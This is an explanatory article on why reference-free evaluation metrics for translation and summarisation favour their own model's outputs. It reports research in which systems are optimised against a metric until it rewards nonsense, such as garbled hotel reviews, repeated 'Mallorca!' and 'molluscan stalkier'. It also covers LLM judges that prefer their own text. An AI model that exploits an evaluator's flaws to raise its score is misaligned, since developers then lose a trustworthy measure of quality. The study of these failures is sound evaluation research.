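# Why reference-free metrics favour their own model's outputs and misjudge better systems

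## Scoring generated text with and without a reference

An automatic metric scores machine-generated text, such as a translation or a summary, so that developers can compare systems without paying people to read every output. Traditional metrics compare the output with a reference, which is a text that a human wrote for the same input. A reference-free metric computes a score from only the input and the output, using a model that has learned something about the task. Errors in that model's judgment of a sentence can therefore make the score wrong.

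Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, give an example in which the reference-free metric Prism-src scores its own model's mistranslation above a correct human translation. The German sentence is "Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater." *Kater* can mean either "hangover" or "tomcat". The human translator wrote "But he is not ill, he only has quite a hangover", while the model inside Prism-src wrote "But he is not sick, he has only one powerful cat." Prism-src gave the human translation -1.6 and the model's translation -0.4, where higher is better.

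The same thing happened with the idiom *mit Mann und Maus*, roughly "with everything available". The model's literal "man and mouse" scored -0.4 and the human translation -4.8. (The human version is also rather free, since it leaves out the opponent, Mainz, so the idiom may not account for the whole gap.)

Deutsch and colleagues claim that a reference-free metric favours the outputs of its own model and of similar models. They also claim that it can underrate a system that is better than its own model, because it penalises improvements that differ from what its model would have written. The first claim can be true without the second, since a metric might overrate its own model and still rank every other system correctly. Two badly translated sentences are not enough to settle the second claim, which is about whole systems. Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021) had already reported, in *Assessing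 Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, that a translation model can rank systems correctly when its own translations are worse than theirs on average.

### The terms, and two simple metrics

The *source* x is the text a system works from, here the German sentence. The *candidate* y is the text being evaluated, and a *reference* r is a text, usually written by a human, that the candidate is scored against. A reference-based metric computes a number M(x, y, r), though many such metrics ignore x. A reference-free metric computes M(x, y) from the probabilities, predictions or verdicts of a model, called its *underlying model*.

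BLEU, which dates from 2002, is the best-known reference-based metric for translation. It counts how many of the candidate's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and it lowers the score of candidates that are too short. Seven of the eleven words in the cat translation occur in the human one, as do three of its ten pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, also counts overlaps. Neither metric measures meaning. "He isn't sick, just badly hung over" is a good translation, but it shares only the word "he" with the reference, so BLEU would score it lower than the cat translation. Later reference-based metrics reduce this problem. BERTScore, for instance, compares embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words in context, so that "ill" and "sick" count as close.

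In translation, reference-free scoring is also called quality estimation. Deutsch and colleagues want to keep that older name because it described the more modest task of flagging translations that a person should correct, rather than ranking systems. They think the newer name encourages people to treat metrics with and without references as interchangeable.

### Why do without a reference

Good references are expensive. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this keeps test sets small and limits evaluation to the few domains that have them. A single reference also captures only one of many correct answers, and they cite earlier work in which the same metric ranked the same systems differently depending on which correct reference it used. For some tasks it is hard to say what the reference should be at all. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text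 Generation*, give the example of conversation, where many quite different replies would be acceptable.

Some uses also need a score while the system is running, when no reference can exist. A translation service may want to know which sentences it can publish unchecked. A developer may want to use *reranking*, in which the system generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Ito and colleagues also list filtering poor examples out of training data and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, where training pushes a system towards higher-scoring outputs.

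Even WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation and the field's main evaluation campaign, has begun to run short of human references. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten language pairs in WMT's 2026 translation task had none. Kanojia and colleagues used *pseudo-references* instead, machine-generated texts that stand in for human ones. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, three reference-free metrics scored the results, a selection program kept one translation for each document, and GPT-5.5 repaired a few of the weakest. In the data for its 2026 evaluation task, WMT (2026) labels each reference as human, post-edited (machine output corrected by a person) or pseudo. Pseudo-references make the two kinds of metric less distinct, because reference-free metrics helped to choose the reference that BLEU compares a candidate with. Kanojia and colleagues warn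 that any bias in that choice passes into every evaluation that uses the reference.

### Four ways to compute a score

**Model probability.** Prism-src contains a translation model that covers 39 languages. To score a candidate, the program gives this model the source and then goes through the candidate token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step the model assigns a probability to the candidate's next token, given the source and the tokens so far. The score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities:

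score(x, y) = (1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

where T is the number of tokens. If the logarithm is the natural one, -0.4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.67 per token and -1.6 to about 0.20. So the model found the words of the cat translation much more predictable than those of the correct one. No human judgment of quality enters the calculation. What Prism-src measures is how likely its own model would have been to write the candidate.

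**Regression on human ratings.** COMET-QE starts from a cross-lingual encoder, a network that turns text in different languages into vectors in one common space. It encodes the source and the candidate, combines the two encodings, and predicts the rating a human would give. Its developers trained it on human ratings of earlier machine translations. CometKiwi, from 2022, follows the same plan. MetricX-25 replaces the encoder with a language model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, which its developers fine-tuned on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. xCOMET marks the faulty stretches of a translation as well as scoring it. The underlying model predicts ratings and writes no translations, so it is less obvious than with Prism-src what "its own output" would be. Ito and colleagues note that the method needs large numbers of good human ratings, which translation has because WMT collects them every year, but most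 other tasks lack.

QuestEval scores a summary by generating and answering questions. It generates questions with their answers from the source article and looks for the answers in the summary, then does the same in the other direction. The score reflects the share of questions answered correctly. Because an article yields far more questions than any summary should answer, QuestEval can also weight them, using another model that predicts how likely a human summary would be to answer each one. This weighting model was trained on thousands of reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles, so QuestEval with weighting depends on references even though it needs none when it scores a summary.

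**LLM judges.** An LLM judge is a large language model that receives the source, the candidate and an instruction to assess quality, and writes out a score. It can also be given two candidates and asked which is better. In a typical recent case, Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, prompt GPT-5.4 to rate each segment of a translation without listing errors or giving reasons, and send up to twenty segments at a time to save money. The main attraction of LLM judges is flexibility, since a new task or criterion needs only a new prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, list cost, opacity and sensitivity to wording among the drawbacks. Another concern is *self-preference*, the tendency to score its own model's outputs above others, because an LLM judge can usually do the task it is judging.

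Fine-tuned rating predictors and LLM judges now dominate translation evaluation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 metrics, including twelve general-purpose language models given the same prompt. One entry, UvA-MT from the University of Amsterdam, still used probability scoring, based on the average token likelihood under a version of Gemma 3 12B. The team had also entered that model in the year's translation contest, so the metric's scores covered the model's own translations.

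Researchers still used the older trained metrics in 2026. Kanojia and colleagues, for example, built their pseudo-references with MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL. But of the five baselines that WMT planned for its 2026 error-detection task, only xCOMET was of this type. The other four were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation, so the researchers scored their new translation model with a GPT-5.6 Sol judge that had no references. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found that even open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agree with human judgments of systems better than the traditional neural metrics do.

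### How researchers test a metric

Statements like these depend on comparing metric scores with human ratings. Each year teams enter translation systems in WMT, human annotators rate the translations, and other teams enter metrics that score the same translations. The human ratings serve as the *ground-truth labels*, the judgements treated as correct when evaluating the metrics. They also determine the final ranking of the translation systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) presents its ranking by automatic metrics as a stopgap until the human ranking is ready.

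For most language pairs in 2025, annotators marked the errors in a translation and then scored it from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). For the other two pairs, the score was calculated from the errors, with one point deducted for each minor error and generally five for each major one.

A system's *system-level score* is its average score over the whole test set. The older way to test a metric is to compute these averages for all systems, once from the metric and once from human ratings, and take Pearson's correlation between the two lists, which is 1 when the paired scores lie on a rising straight line. On WMT's 2019 data, which covered 18 language pairs with about twelve systems each, Agrawal and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.911 for BLEU and 0.861 for reference-free Prism. They first removed outliers, because one very bad system that any metric would rank last can push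 the correlation close to 1 and hide how poorly the metric separates the rest.

Pairwise accuracy avoids some of this by considering only the order in which a metric ranks systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and if a metric ranks 36 of them in the same order as the human ratings, its accuracy is 80%. WMT now uses *soft* pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for the statistical certainty of each difference, so reversing two systems that the human ratings barely separate lowers a metric's score only slightly. A segment-level version compares different translations of the same passage.

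Some of the 2025 results of Lavie and colleagues, averaged over the 14 language pairs that had references, were as follows.

| Metric | Kind | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| GEMBA-v2 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| BLEU | word overlap with a reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25-QE | rating predictor, no reference | 0.681 | 0.524 |
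| CometKiwi-22 | rating predictor, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | source only, ignores the translation | 0.509 | 0.193 |
| UvA-MT | model probability, no reference | 0.466 | 0.464 |

Sentinel-src is a dummy metric that predicts a score from the source alone, so it cannot distinguish between systems, and its 0.509 is close to chance. CometKiwi, one of the top reference-free metrics of 2022, did barely better at the system level. The year of this test was unusual, though. The organisers had picked sources that were hard to translate, the segments were longer and fewer than before, and the organisers could not fully explain why plain word overlap did so well. Kanojia and colleagues reanalysed the 2025 human ratings for seven language pairs and also found weak agreement. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.29 for MetricX-24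 and 0.12 for xCOMET-XL. Ignoring ties, the two metrics ordered about 64% and 56% of the pairs correctly.

An average over all pairs of systems is a poor measure of how a metric treats any one system. Suppose a metric ranks ten systems in the same order as human raters, except that it puts the system built on its own underlying model first and the raters put that system last. The metric gets nine of the 45 pairs wrong, so its pairwise accuracy is 80%, slightly better than BLEU's 77% in 2025.

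## A reference-free metric as a model of the task

In the ten-system example, the metric ranked its own model first. Deutsch and colleagues argue that every reference-free metric does this by definition, so its top-ranked system is known without comparing any systems.

### The argument

A program that translates or summarises has two parts. One is a scoring function θ(x, y), which gives a number to any candidate y for a source x. In a translation model the number is usually the logarithm of a probability. The other is a search procedure that looks for the candidate with the highest number:

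f(x) = argmax θ(x, y)

Here "argmax" means the y, out of all possible texts, at which the function is largest. A reference-free metric M(x, y) also takes a source and a candidate and returns a number, so it can stand in the same place:

g(x) = argmax M(x, y)

This g is itself a translation system or a summariser, and no other system can score higher under M. Suppose M is Prism-src and the *Kater* sentence has only two possible translations, the human one with "hangover" and the one with "cat", which Prism-src scored higher. Then g would return the "cat" translation and outscore a system that returned the human one.

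Deutsch and colleagues conclude that if a field measures progress by M, researchers can raise their scores by searching more thoroughly for outputs that M scores highly, without building a better model of the task. The quality of the resulting text is limited by how accurately M measures quality.

### What a reference changes

A reference-based score M(x, y, r) also depends on the reference r, which the system does not have when it translates. Under BLEU, the best possible y is r itself. Without r, a developer can at most guess which references are likely and pick the candidate that would score best against them on average. Computing this average exactly would require knowing how human translators would translate x, which is most of the translation problem.

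*Minimum Bayes risk decoding* approximates that average. The program draws many translations from a translation model, treats each as if it were a reference, and keeps the candidate that scores best against the others. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) used 1,000 translations per sentence, which required a million metric calculations for each sentence. Deutsch and colleagues accept that this method can also bias outputs towards a metric, but argue that it only approximates the score a human reference would give, whereas a developer can compute a reference-free score exactly.

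A reference protects against this only to the extent that the metric uses it, though. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, fine-tuned translation systems to raise one metric at a time. When they did this with BLEURT, a reference-based metric trained on human ratings, the English-to-German system began to translate unrelated sentences as a garbled German hotel review. One version of the review appeared 689 times in the output for a test set of 3,003 sentences. BLEURT gives it 0.87 when the reference is "123" and 0.83 when the reference is "May the sunshine always be with you." A developer with such a text can get a high score without guessing r. The same training with COMET, the reference-based counterpart of COMET-QE, caused no such collapse, although BLEU fell by about 15%.

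### Three ways to search for the top score

Nobody can score every possible text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 words allows more translations of up to 20 words than there are atoms in the observable universe (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019, *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*). Deutsch and colleagues therefore used three approximate searches, none of which needs a reference.

Prism-src was the easy case because its model already translates. They ran that model with *beam search*, which builds a translation token by token and keeps only the few most probable partial translations at each step.

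QuestEval cannot write summaries, so a program built them from the article's own sentences. The program scores every sentence alone and keeps the one with the highest QuestEval score. It then tries adding each remaining sentence, keeps the best addition, and repeats this until the summary reaches a set length. For a three-sentence summary of a 30-sentence article, this takes 87 scorings, compared with 4,060 for trying every combination. Researchers use nearly the same procedure to label training data for summarisers that extract sentences, but they score against a human summary, so they cannot use it on a new article that lacks one.

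For COMET-QE they used reranking. Facebook's WMT 2019 translation system produced a list of candidates by beam search, and they kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. They could do this only for German and Russian, to and from English, because those were the language pairs for which Facebook's model was available.

They compared the results with outputs that people had already rated. For translation, they used WMT 2019, with 10 to 20 systems per language pair. For summaries, they used SummEval (16 models) and REALSumm (25 models), both based on CNN/DailyMail. In every language pair and both summary collections, the searched outputs scored highest under the metric that had guided the search. From German to English, the best WMT system had a COMET-QE score of 0.347, and reranking reached 0.478, 38% higher.

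Reference-based metrics ranked these outputs much lower. BLEURT put the Prism-src translations at about the average of the competing systems. On REALSumm, the summaries chosen for QuestEval were among the worst by ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of neighbouring words a summary shares with its reference.

No human rated any of these outputs. Deutsch and colleagues say that a fair comparison would have meant re-rating all the other systems too, which would have been too expensive. BLEURT and ROUGE stand in for quality here, and both can misjudge it. BLEURT gives high marks to the hotel review, and ROUGE may give low marks to a good summary made of whole article sentences because it shares few phrases with a human summary.

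### What human raters thought of reranked translations

Two other groups did collect human ratings of translations selected by COMET-QE. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) generated up to 200 candidates per sentence and asked annotators to rate the selected ones from 1 to 5. The WMT20 tests used Facebook's 2019 models, and the IWSLT17 tests used small models, each trained on a little over 200,000 examples.

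| Test | Beam search | Highest COMET-QE | Tuned mix of metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, WMT20 | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.33 |
| English–Russian, WMT20 | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.65 |
| English–German, IWSLT17 | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.90 |
| English–French, IWSLT17 | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.05 |

Selecting by COMET-QE alone raised the COMET score and lowered the human rating in all four tests, though in one the rating fell by only 0.01. Experts then marked individual errors in the WMT20 translations and found 80 critical errors in the Russian selected by COMET-QE, against 49 in the beam search output. Human evaluation thus confirmed for COMET-QE what Deutsch and colleagues had inferred from BLEURT.

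The last column is awkward for a sweeping version of their argument. The tuned mix is a weighted sum of four reference-free metrics and the translation model's own log-probability. Fernandes and colleagues set the weights beforehand, on separate data, so as to maximise COMET against human references. Once the weights are fixed, the sum depends on x and y alone, which makes it a reference-free metric too. Yet its top-scoring candidates got higher human ratings than beam search in every test. (The differences were statistically significant only for IWSLT17, but the expert error marking also found a significant gain for Russian.)

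Freitag and colleagues used COMET-QE to choose among 1,000 random samples from an English-to-German model. Professional translators rated the results from 0 to 6. Beam search scored 4.47, while the translations chosen by the 2020 and 2021 versions of COMET-QE scored 4.05 and 3.44. Some of COMET-QE's choices had nothing to do with the source. The researchers suspect this happened because random samples include some very bad translations. Minimum Bayes risk decoding with BLEURT scored 4.67 using the same kind of candidate list, probably because an outlier resembles none of the other candidates and so gets a low average.

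### What follows from the form M(x, y)

The formal step applies to any function of x and y, including the marks a bilingual annotator gives after reading a source and a candidate. Each annotator therefore has a "perfect system", the one whose translations would always get that annotator's top mark. If the annotator is accurate, those translations are excellent, and nobody treats the existence of such a system as an objection to human rating. Agrawal and colleagues even cite evidence that annotators should judge from the source alone.

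Sentinel-src, the dummy metric that ignores the translation, is at the other extreme. All candidates tie under it, so every translation system, good or terrible, gets the top score.

Because the metric needs no reference, a developer can find and exploit its errors without one. This does not show that the metric's highest-scoring text is bad, which depends on those errors, and researchers have to measure them.

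Deutsch and colleagues also write that the "perfect" model is already known. It is known in the sense that one can write down its formula, which is not the same as having a program that runs. (Strictly, an argmax may not even exist, because the set of texts is infinite and a score could keep creeping up as the text gets longer. A length limit fixes this.)

### Explicit and implicit generators

Prism-src and UvA-MT are explicit generators. The known model in each case is a program, and "its own output" means the text that program produces when run.

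COMET-QE is an implicit model of the task. It can produce translations only when combined with a search procedure and, usually, another system that supplies the candidates. Reranking Facebook's outputs gives one set of "COMET-QE translations", and reranking a different candidate list gives another. QuestEval is implicit for the same reason.

LLM judges fall in between. An LLM can translate, so it has outputs of its own, but it scores translations using a separate prompt. The translation it writes is not mathematically guaranteed to be the one it would score highest. We therefore can't tell from the argmax argument whether a judge favours its own text, and this has to be tested.

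*Breeding Machine Translations* (Jon and Bojar, 2023) searched beyond a fixed list of translations and showed how far an implicit generator's optimum can lie from ordinary translation. It started from 40 Czech-to-English translations per sentence and ran a genetic algorithm for 300 generations, splicing translations together, swapping words in and out, and favouring the versions with the best scores. It then checked the results with UniTE, a reference-based metric that the search had not used.

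| How the translation was chosen | COMET-QE | UniTE |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model's own choice | 0.244 | 0.300 |
| Best of the 40 by COMET-QE | 0.384 | 0.327 |
| Genetic search, words from the 40 and a dictionary | 0.555 | 0.032 |
| Genetic search, words from an English word list | 0.551 | -0.326 |

Picking the candidate with the best COMET-QE score out of 40 improved translations slightly according to UniTE, though BLEU fell a little. Getting closer to the highest possible COMET-QE score ruined the text. One correct translation, "Model was killed by chef", became "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier", which COMET-QE scored higher.

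Access to a reference made the metric harder to exploit. In a separate run with the full word list, the search raised COMET-QE while lowering UniTE for 142 of 150 sentences. When the search instead targeted reference-based COMET, with the human references supplied, this happened for only 57. The test set was small and no people rated the results, but "molluscan stalkier" is clearly wrong even without human ratings.

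### A model's most probable text is not its usual text

Even with an explicit generator, the most probable output can be very different from the usual output. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote an exact search, which is guaranteed to find a translation model's most probable output. Each added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so the search can drop a partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran the search on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, and for 51.8% of them the most probable translation was empty. Ordinary beam search never returned an empty translation and had a BLEU score of 30.3, compared with 2.1 for the exact search.

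A 20-token translation with a probability of 0.67 per token has a total probability of about one in 3,000. An empty translation involves only the probability of stopping at once, so if that is one in 1,000, the empty translation is more probable than the 20-token one.

Better training may not cure this. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) found that LLaMA-7B's most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. It also argues that a perfectly trained model would have the same problem. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but one training example in a trillion is one of ten bad texts instead. Each bad text then has a probability of one in ten trillion, far above that of any single good abstract. A perfect model would therefore rank a bad text first, although sampling from it would produce one only once in a trillion tries.

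Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, randomly sampled 1,000 translations of each test sentence from translation models. Depending on the language pair, the empty translation appeared at least once for 2.8% to 33.3% of the sentences, and for those sentences it made up only about 1.2 of the 1,000 samples on average. Between English and German, even the beam search output was among the samples for fewer than half the sentences. "What the model would have written" could therefore mean its most probable text, its beam search output or a typical sample, and these three often differ from one another.

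Prism-src avoids the empty translation because it averages over tokens. An empty translation with a probability of one in 1,000 scores -6.9, far below the -0.4 that the cat translation got. Stahlberg and Byrne also tried exact search with an averaged score, on about half their test set and with a cap on length. This got a BLEU of 36.4, practically the same as the 36.3 from beam search with that score. So within normal lengths, the translation that maximises a score like Prism-src's seems to be fairly ordinary.

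Heavier optimisation can still make such a score unreliable. For English to German, Yan and colleagues used a version of BARTScore that measures the probability of the translation given the source, much as Prism-src does. Training a system to increase this score succeeded, but BLEU fell to zero. For German to English, they used a version of BARTScore that compares the translation with a reference, and the system learned to repeat "Mallorca!" over and over.

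Deutsch and colleagues studied Prism-src translations produced by beam search, which are the model's usual output rather than its true optimum. They later found that systems score higher the more their outputs resemble these translations. This finding is more relevant in practice because competing systems also use beam search or something similar.

### Why not translate with the metric?

Agrawal and colleagues raise an objection to all reference-free scoring. If a model can score translations reliably, why not use it to produce better ones? One of their answers is that, in practice, the scoring model may be too large to deploy, or there may be no efficient way to search for the translations it scores highest. COMET-QE, for instance, rates finished translations, so it is little help in choosing the next word of an unfinished one.

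Engineers can partly remove that obstacle. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes a translation model, Tower 7B, with an added component that estimates quality token by token. The researchers trained this component on translations in which experts had marked the errors, and its estimates steer the translation as the model writes it.

The other answer from Agrawal and colleagues is that ranking translations and producing them are different abilities, as their own middling translation model showed. A metric used for ranking only has to be right about the differences between the candidates it receives, but when a generator maximises that metric, the metric has to be right about every possible text, including texts that no translation system would write. Jon and Bojar similarly observe that COMET-QE and COMET agree with human ratings about equally well on well-formed translations but differ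 greatly in how easily nonsense gets a high score.

In practice, developers use metrics to generate translations, mostly by reranking, and a good mix of metrics improves the results. Jon and Bojar's genetic search also worked better when it maximised the sum of COMET-QE, COMET and BLEU, using its own candidates as references. Its UniTE score rose to 0.395, compared with 0.369 for the best reranking. A text that exploits a flaw in one metric tends to score lower on the others.

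The drawback is that the metric no longer provides an independent check on the system that used it. *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) goes further, building systems specifically to exploit four reference-free metrics for grammar correction. Those systems outscored state-of-the-art ones. The paper too suggests combining metrics, and it recommends testing future metrics against deliberate attacks as well as for correlation with human ratings.

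## Why the metric prefers its own model's outputs and similar ones

The argmax argument concerns only a metric's top-scoring output. Deutsch and colleagues also claim that other systems score higher the more their outputs resemble that top-scoring output. For metrics built on probabilities, such as Prism-src, a short calculation shows part of this claim. For COMET-QE and QuestEval, the evidence comes from experiments, which are hard to interpret because good translations resemble one another anyway.

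### What a probability-based metric rewards

Take one source sentence. Let M(y) be the probability that the metric's model gives to a candidate y, and let S(y) be the probability that some system outputs y. If the metric scores y by log M(y), the system's expected score is

Σ S(y) log M(y)

where the sum runs over all candidates. Since log M(y) equals log S(y) minus log [S(y)/M(y)], the sum splits into two parts:

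Σ S(y) log M(y) = −H(S) − D(S‖M)

H(S) is the *entropy* of the system, −Σ S(y) log S(y). It measures how unpredictable the output is and is zero for a system that always gives the same translation. D(S‖M) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of S from M, Σ S(y) log [S(y)/M(y)]. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when the system often produces texts that M considers improbable. With the sign reversed, the whole sum is called the cross-entropy. A system can therefore raise its score by resembling M or by becoming more predictable. The formula has no term for translation quality, so quality affects the score only to the extent that M gives better translations higher probabilities.

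Suppose a sentence has three possible translations, A, B and C, and M gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. C is the best, and a human translator always chooses it.

| System | Entropy | Divergence from M | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| Random samples from M | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Always B | 0 | 1.20 | −1.20 |
| A, B and C equally often | 1.10 | 0.24 | −1.34 |
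| Always C (the human) | 0 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

The human gets the lowest possible score. If the translator switched to A half the time, the score would rise to −1.41 and the translations would get worse.

A system that reproduces M perfectly also scores lower than one that always gives M's most probable output, because an average of log M(y) cannot exceed its largest value, here log 0.6. The system that picks evenly is much closer to M by divergence than "always B" is, but it scores lower because it sometimes picks C. The metric therefore favours systems that produce its model's top output, so it is slightly inaccurate to say that it favours systems like its own model. A random sample from the model may score poorly.

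Most translation systems in these tests use beam search and return one fixed translation per source, so their entropy is zero and the score depends only on the probability M assigns to that translation. Entropy matters more for systems that sample their outputs, as chatbots usually do.

### Predictable text without a source

The same problem arises in evaluating diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it word by word. Researchers often report these models' *generative perplexity*, which measures how predictable their freely generated text is under a fixed older model, typically GPT-2 Large. Lower values are considered better. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, use the decomposition above to show that a generator gets the best possible value by repeating the older model's most probable text forever.

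They also built generators that need no training. One of them, Periodic-400, lists the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order of frequency, then repeats the list. It scored 19.6, compared with 20.7 for Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 17.1 for real web text. On another corpus, a similar list of 64 tokens scored 29.4 and real text 56.9. A translation metric also uses the source, so a fixed word list would presumably do badly there. But the example shows that highly predictable text can be very poor when a metric measures only predictability.

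In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2 Large to score text from all four sizes of GPT-2. Large came first with 7.5, followed by XL with 8.5, Medium with 11.4 and Small with 12.5. The only error was ranking Large, the scoring model itself, above the more powerful XL.

### Where the calculation stops

Prism-src follows the formula except that it divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. Thompson and Post (2020), who developed it, chose this average because they found in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* that it worked slightly better than the sum. With the average, the split into entropy and divergence holds exactly only if all candidates are equally long. A ten-token translation with a total of −4 averages −0.4, while a five-token one with a total of −3 averages −0.6, so the shorter translation has the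 higher sum but the longer one has the higher average. The metric still favours its own model's outputs and similar ones, because the score is still high when the model gives the words high probability.

A text can share nearly all its words with the model's preferred output and still be improbable under the model. Thompson and Post gave their model the English sentence "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid" and had it score other English sentences as paraphrases. The same sentence with "Berlin" in place of "Madrid" scored −1.06. "Jason attended the University of Madrid" scored better, at −0.57, although it shares fewer words with the original (a sentence-level BLEU of 41, against 78 for the "Berlin" sentence). The model penalised the change of meaning more than the change of wording. A metric's preference for outputs close to its model's own can therefore be partly a preference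 for outputs with the same meaning, which a metric should have.

COMET-QE and QuestEval do not assign probabilities to texts, so the formula does not apply to them. Each has a highest-scoring output, but outputs similar to it do not necessarily score well. Deutsch and colleagues write that it would "intuitively follow" that systems whose outputs are closer to the top output score higher, and they tested this.

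### Scoring systems against the metric's own output

For each reference-free metric, Deutsch and colleagues took the high-scoring outputs they had already found by search and used them as pseudo-references. They scored every competing system against these with an ordinary reference-based metric such as BERTScore, which measures how closely each system's outputs resemble text that the reference-free metric scores highly. They then correlated the results with the reference-free metric's own scores for the same systems.

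For translation, the average correlations were as follows.

| Metric and source of the pseudo-references | Language pairs | BERTScore | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prism-src, beam search with its own model | 16 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Prism-src, best of Facebook's candidates | 4 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| COMET-QE, best of Facebook's candidates | 4 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

For QuestEval, the correlation averaged 0.88 over the two summary collections when resemblance was measured with QAEval, 0.84 with ROUGE-2 and 0.74 with BERTScore. QAEval also generates questions, though from the reference, and checks whether the summary answers them, so the two metrics might agree only because their designs are so similar.

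Some individual correlations are much weaker. For Prism-src from French to German, the correlation was 0.82 when resemblance was measured with BERTScore but only 0.16 with BLEURT. For QuestEval on SummEval, it fell to 0.19 when the pseudo-references were reranked summaries from BART, a pretrained text generator, and resemblance was measured with BERTScore. So the relationship depends on how one measures resemblance, and the headline figures come from the measures that showed it most strongly.

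Deutsch and colleagues conclude that using a reference-free metric is roughly equivalent to scoring systems' outputs against a machine-written reference. They take this as evidence that the metric favours outputs like those of its own model.

### How much of this is shared quality?

Translation quality could also explain these correlations. A good translation resembles almost any other decent translation of the same sentence more closely than a bad one does. If Prism-src's own translations are decent, closeness to them is a rough measure of quality. Prism-src's scores also measure quality to some extent, so they would correlate with this closeness even if the metric were not biased towards its own model's style.

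If two measures each correlate with human ratings, and quality is the only thing that connects them, their correlation with each other is the product of those two correlations. On the WMT 2019 data, reference-free Prism correlates with human ratings at 0.861 once outliers are removed. If closeness to Prism's own output correlated with human ratings equally well, quality alone would produce a correlation of about 0.74 between the two measures. That is well below 0.95, so Prism could also have a real preference for outputs similar to its own.

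But Deutsch and colleagues do not mention removing outliers, and leaving them in can have a large effect. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) repeatedly drew random samples of ten from the 22 English-to-German systems in the same data. Whenever a sample included the worst system, every metric correlated with human ratings at more than 0.97. Two measures that each correlate with human ratings at 0.97 would correlate with each other at about 0.94 just because both track quality, so Prism-src's correlation of 0.99 for this language pair is weak evidence of favouritism.

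A proper control would repeat the test with translations independent of the metric, or hold the human ratings constant while comparing closeness and score. The paper's appendix does neither. The closest it comes is the second row of the table, where Facebook's model wrote the pseudo-references and Prism-src only selected among them. On the same four language pairs, the correlation with BERTScore was just 0.01 lower than with text from Prism-src's own model, as one would expect if shared quality explained much of the correlation. This control is imperfect, because Prism-src would have selected the candidates closest to its own model's preferences.

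The pseudo-references that Kanojia and colleagues built for WMT's 2026 contest provide more direct evidence, because humans rated the competing systems. The researchers ranked 30 systems by chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, on 1,363 segments that also had a human translation. Kendall's tau with the ranking from human ratings was 0.83 using the machine-written references and 0.82 using the human ones. Closeness to a decent machine translation therefore predicted quality about as well as closeness to a human translation.

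The same experiment also found favouritism. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of the pseudo-references, and the GPT-5.5 system got the highest chrF of all, 64.0, although human raters put it eighth. On nearly a quarter of the documents, it was being compared with text from its own model. Pseudo-references can therefore rank systems well overall while overrating the one that helped to write them. (This comparison used chrF, so the favouritism here comes from the references and not from the score of a reference-free metric.)

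### Do systems close to the metric get ranked too high?

Agrawal and colleagues had asked this question a year before Deutsch and colleagues published their correlations. They assumed that a translation model used as a metric would prefer its own output, and wanted to know how different another system must be before the model can score it fairly.

Agrawal and colleagues tested a larger version of Prism, with 1.8 billion parameters. They had it translate the test sentences and then computed each competing system's *cross-BLEU*, which is its BLEU score with the model's translation as the reference. For each of several language pairs, they took the systems with the highest and lowest cross-BLEU and compared the metric's ranking of them with the human ranking. A biased metric should rank the closest system too high and the farthest too low. This metric ranked both kinds of system too high in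 some cases and too low in others, and they found no evidence of a strong bias.

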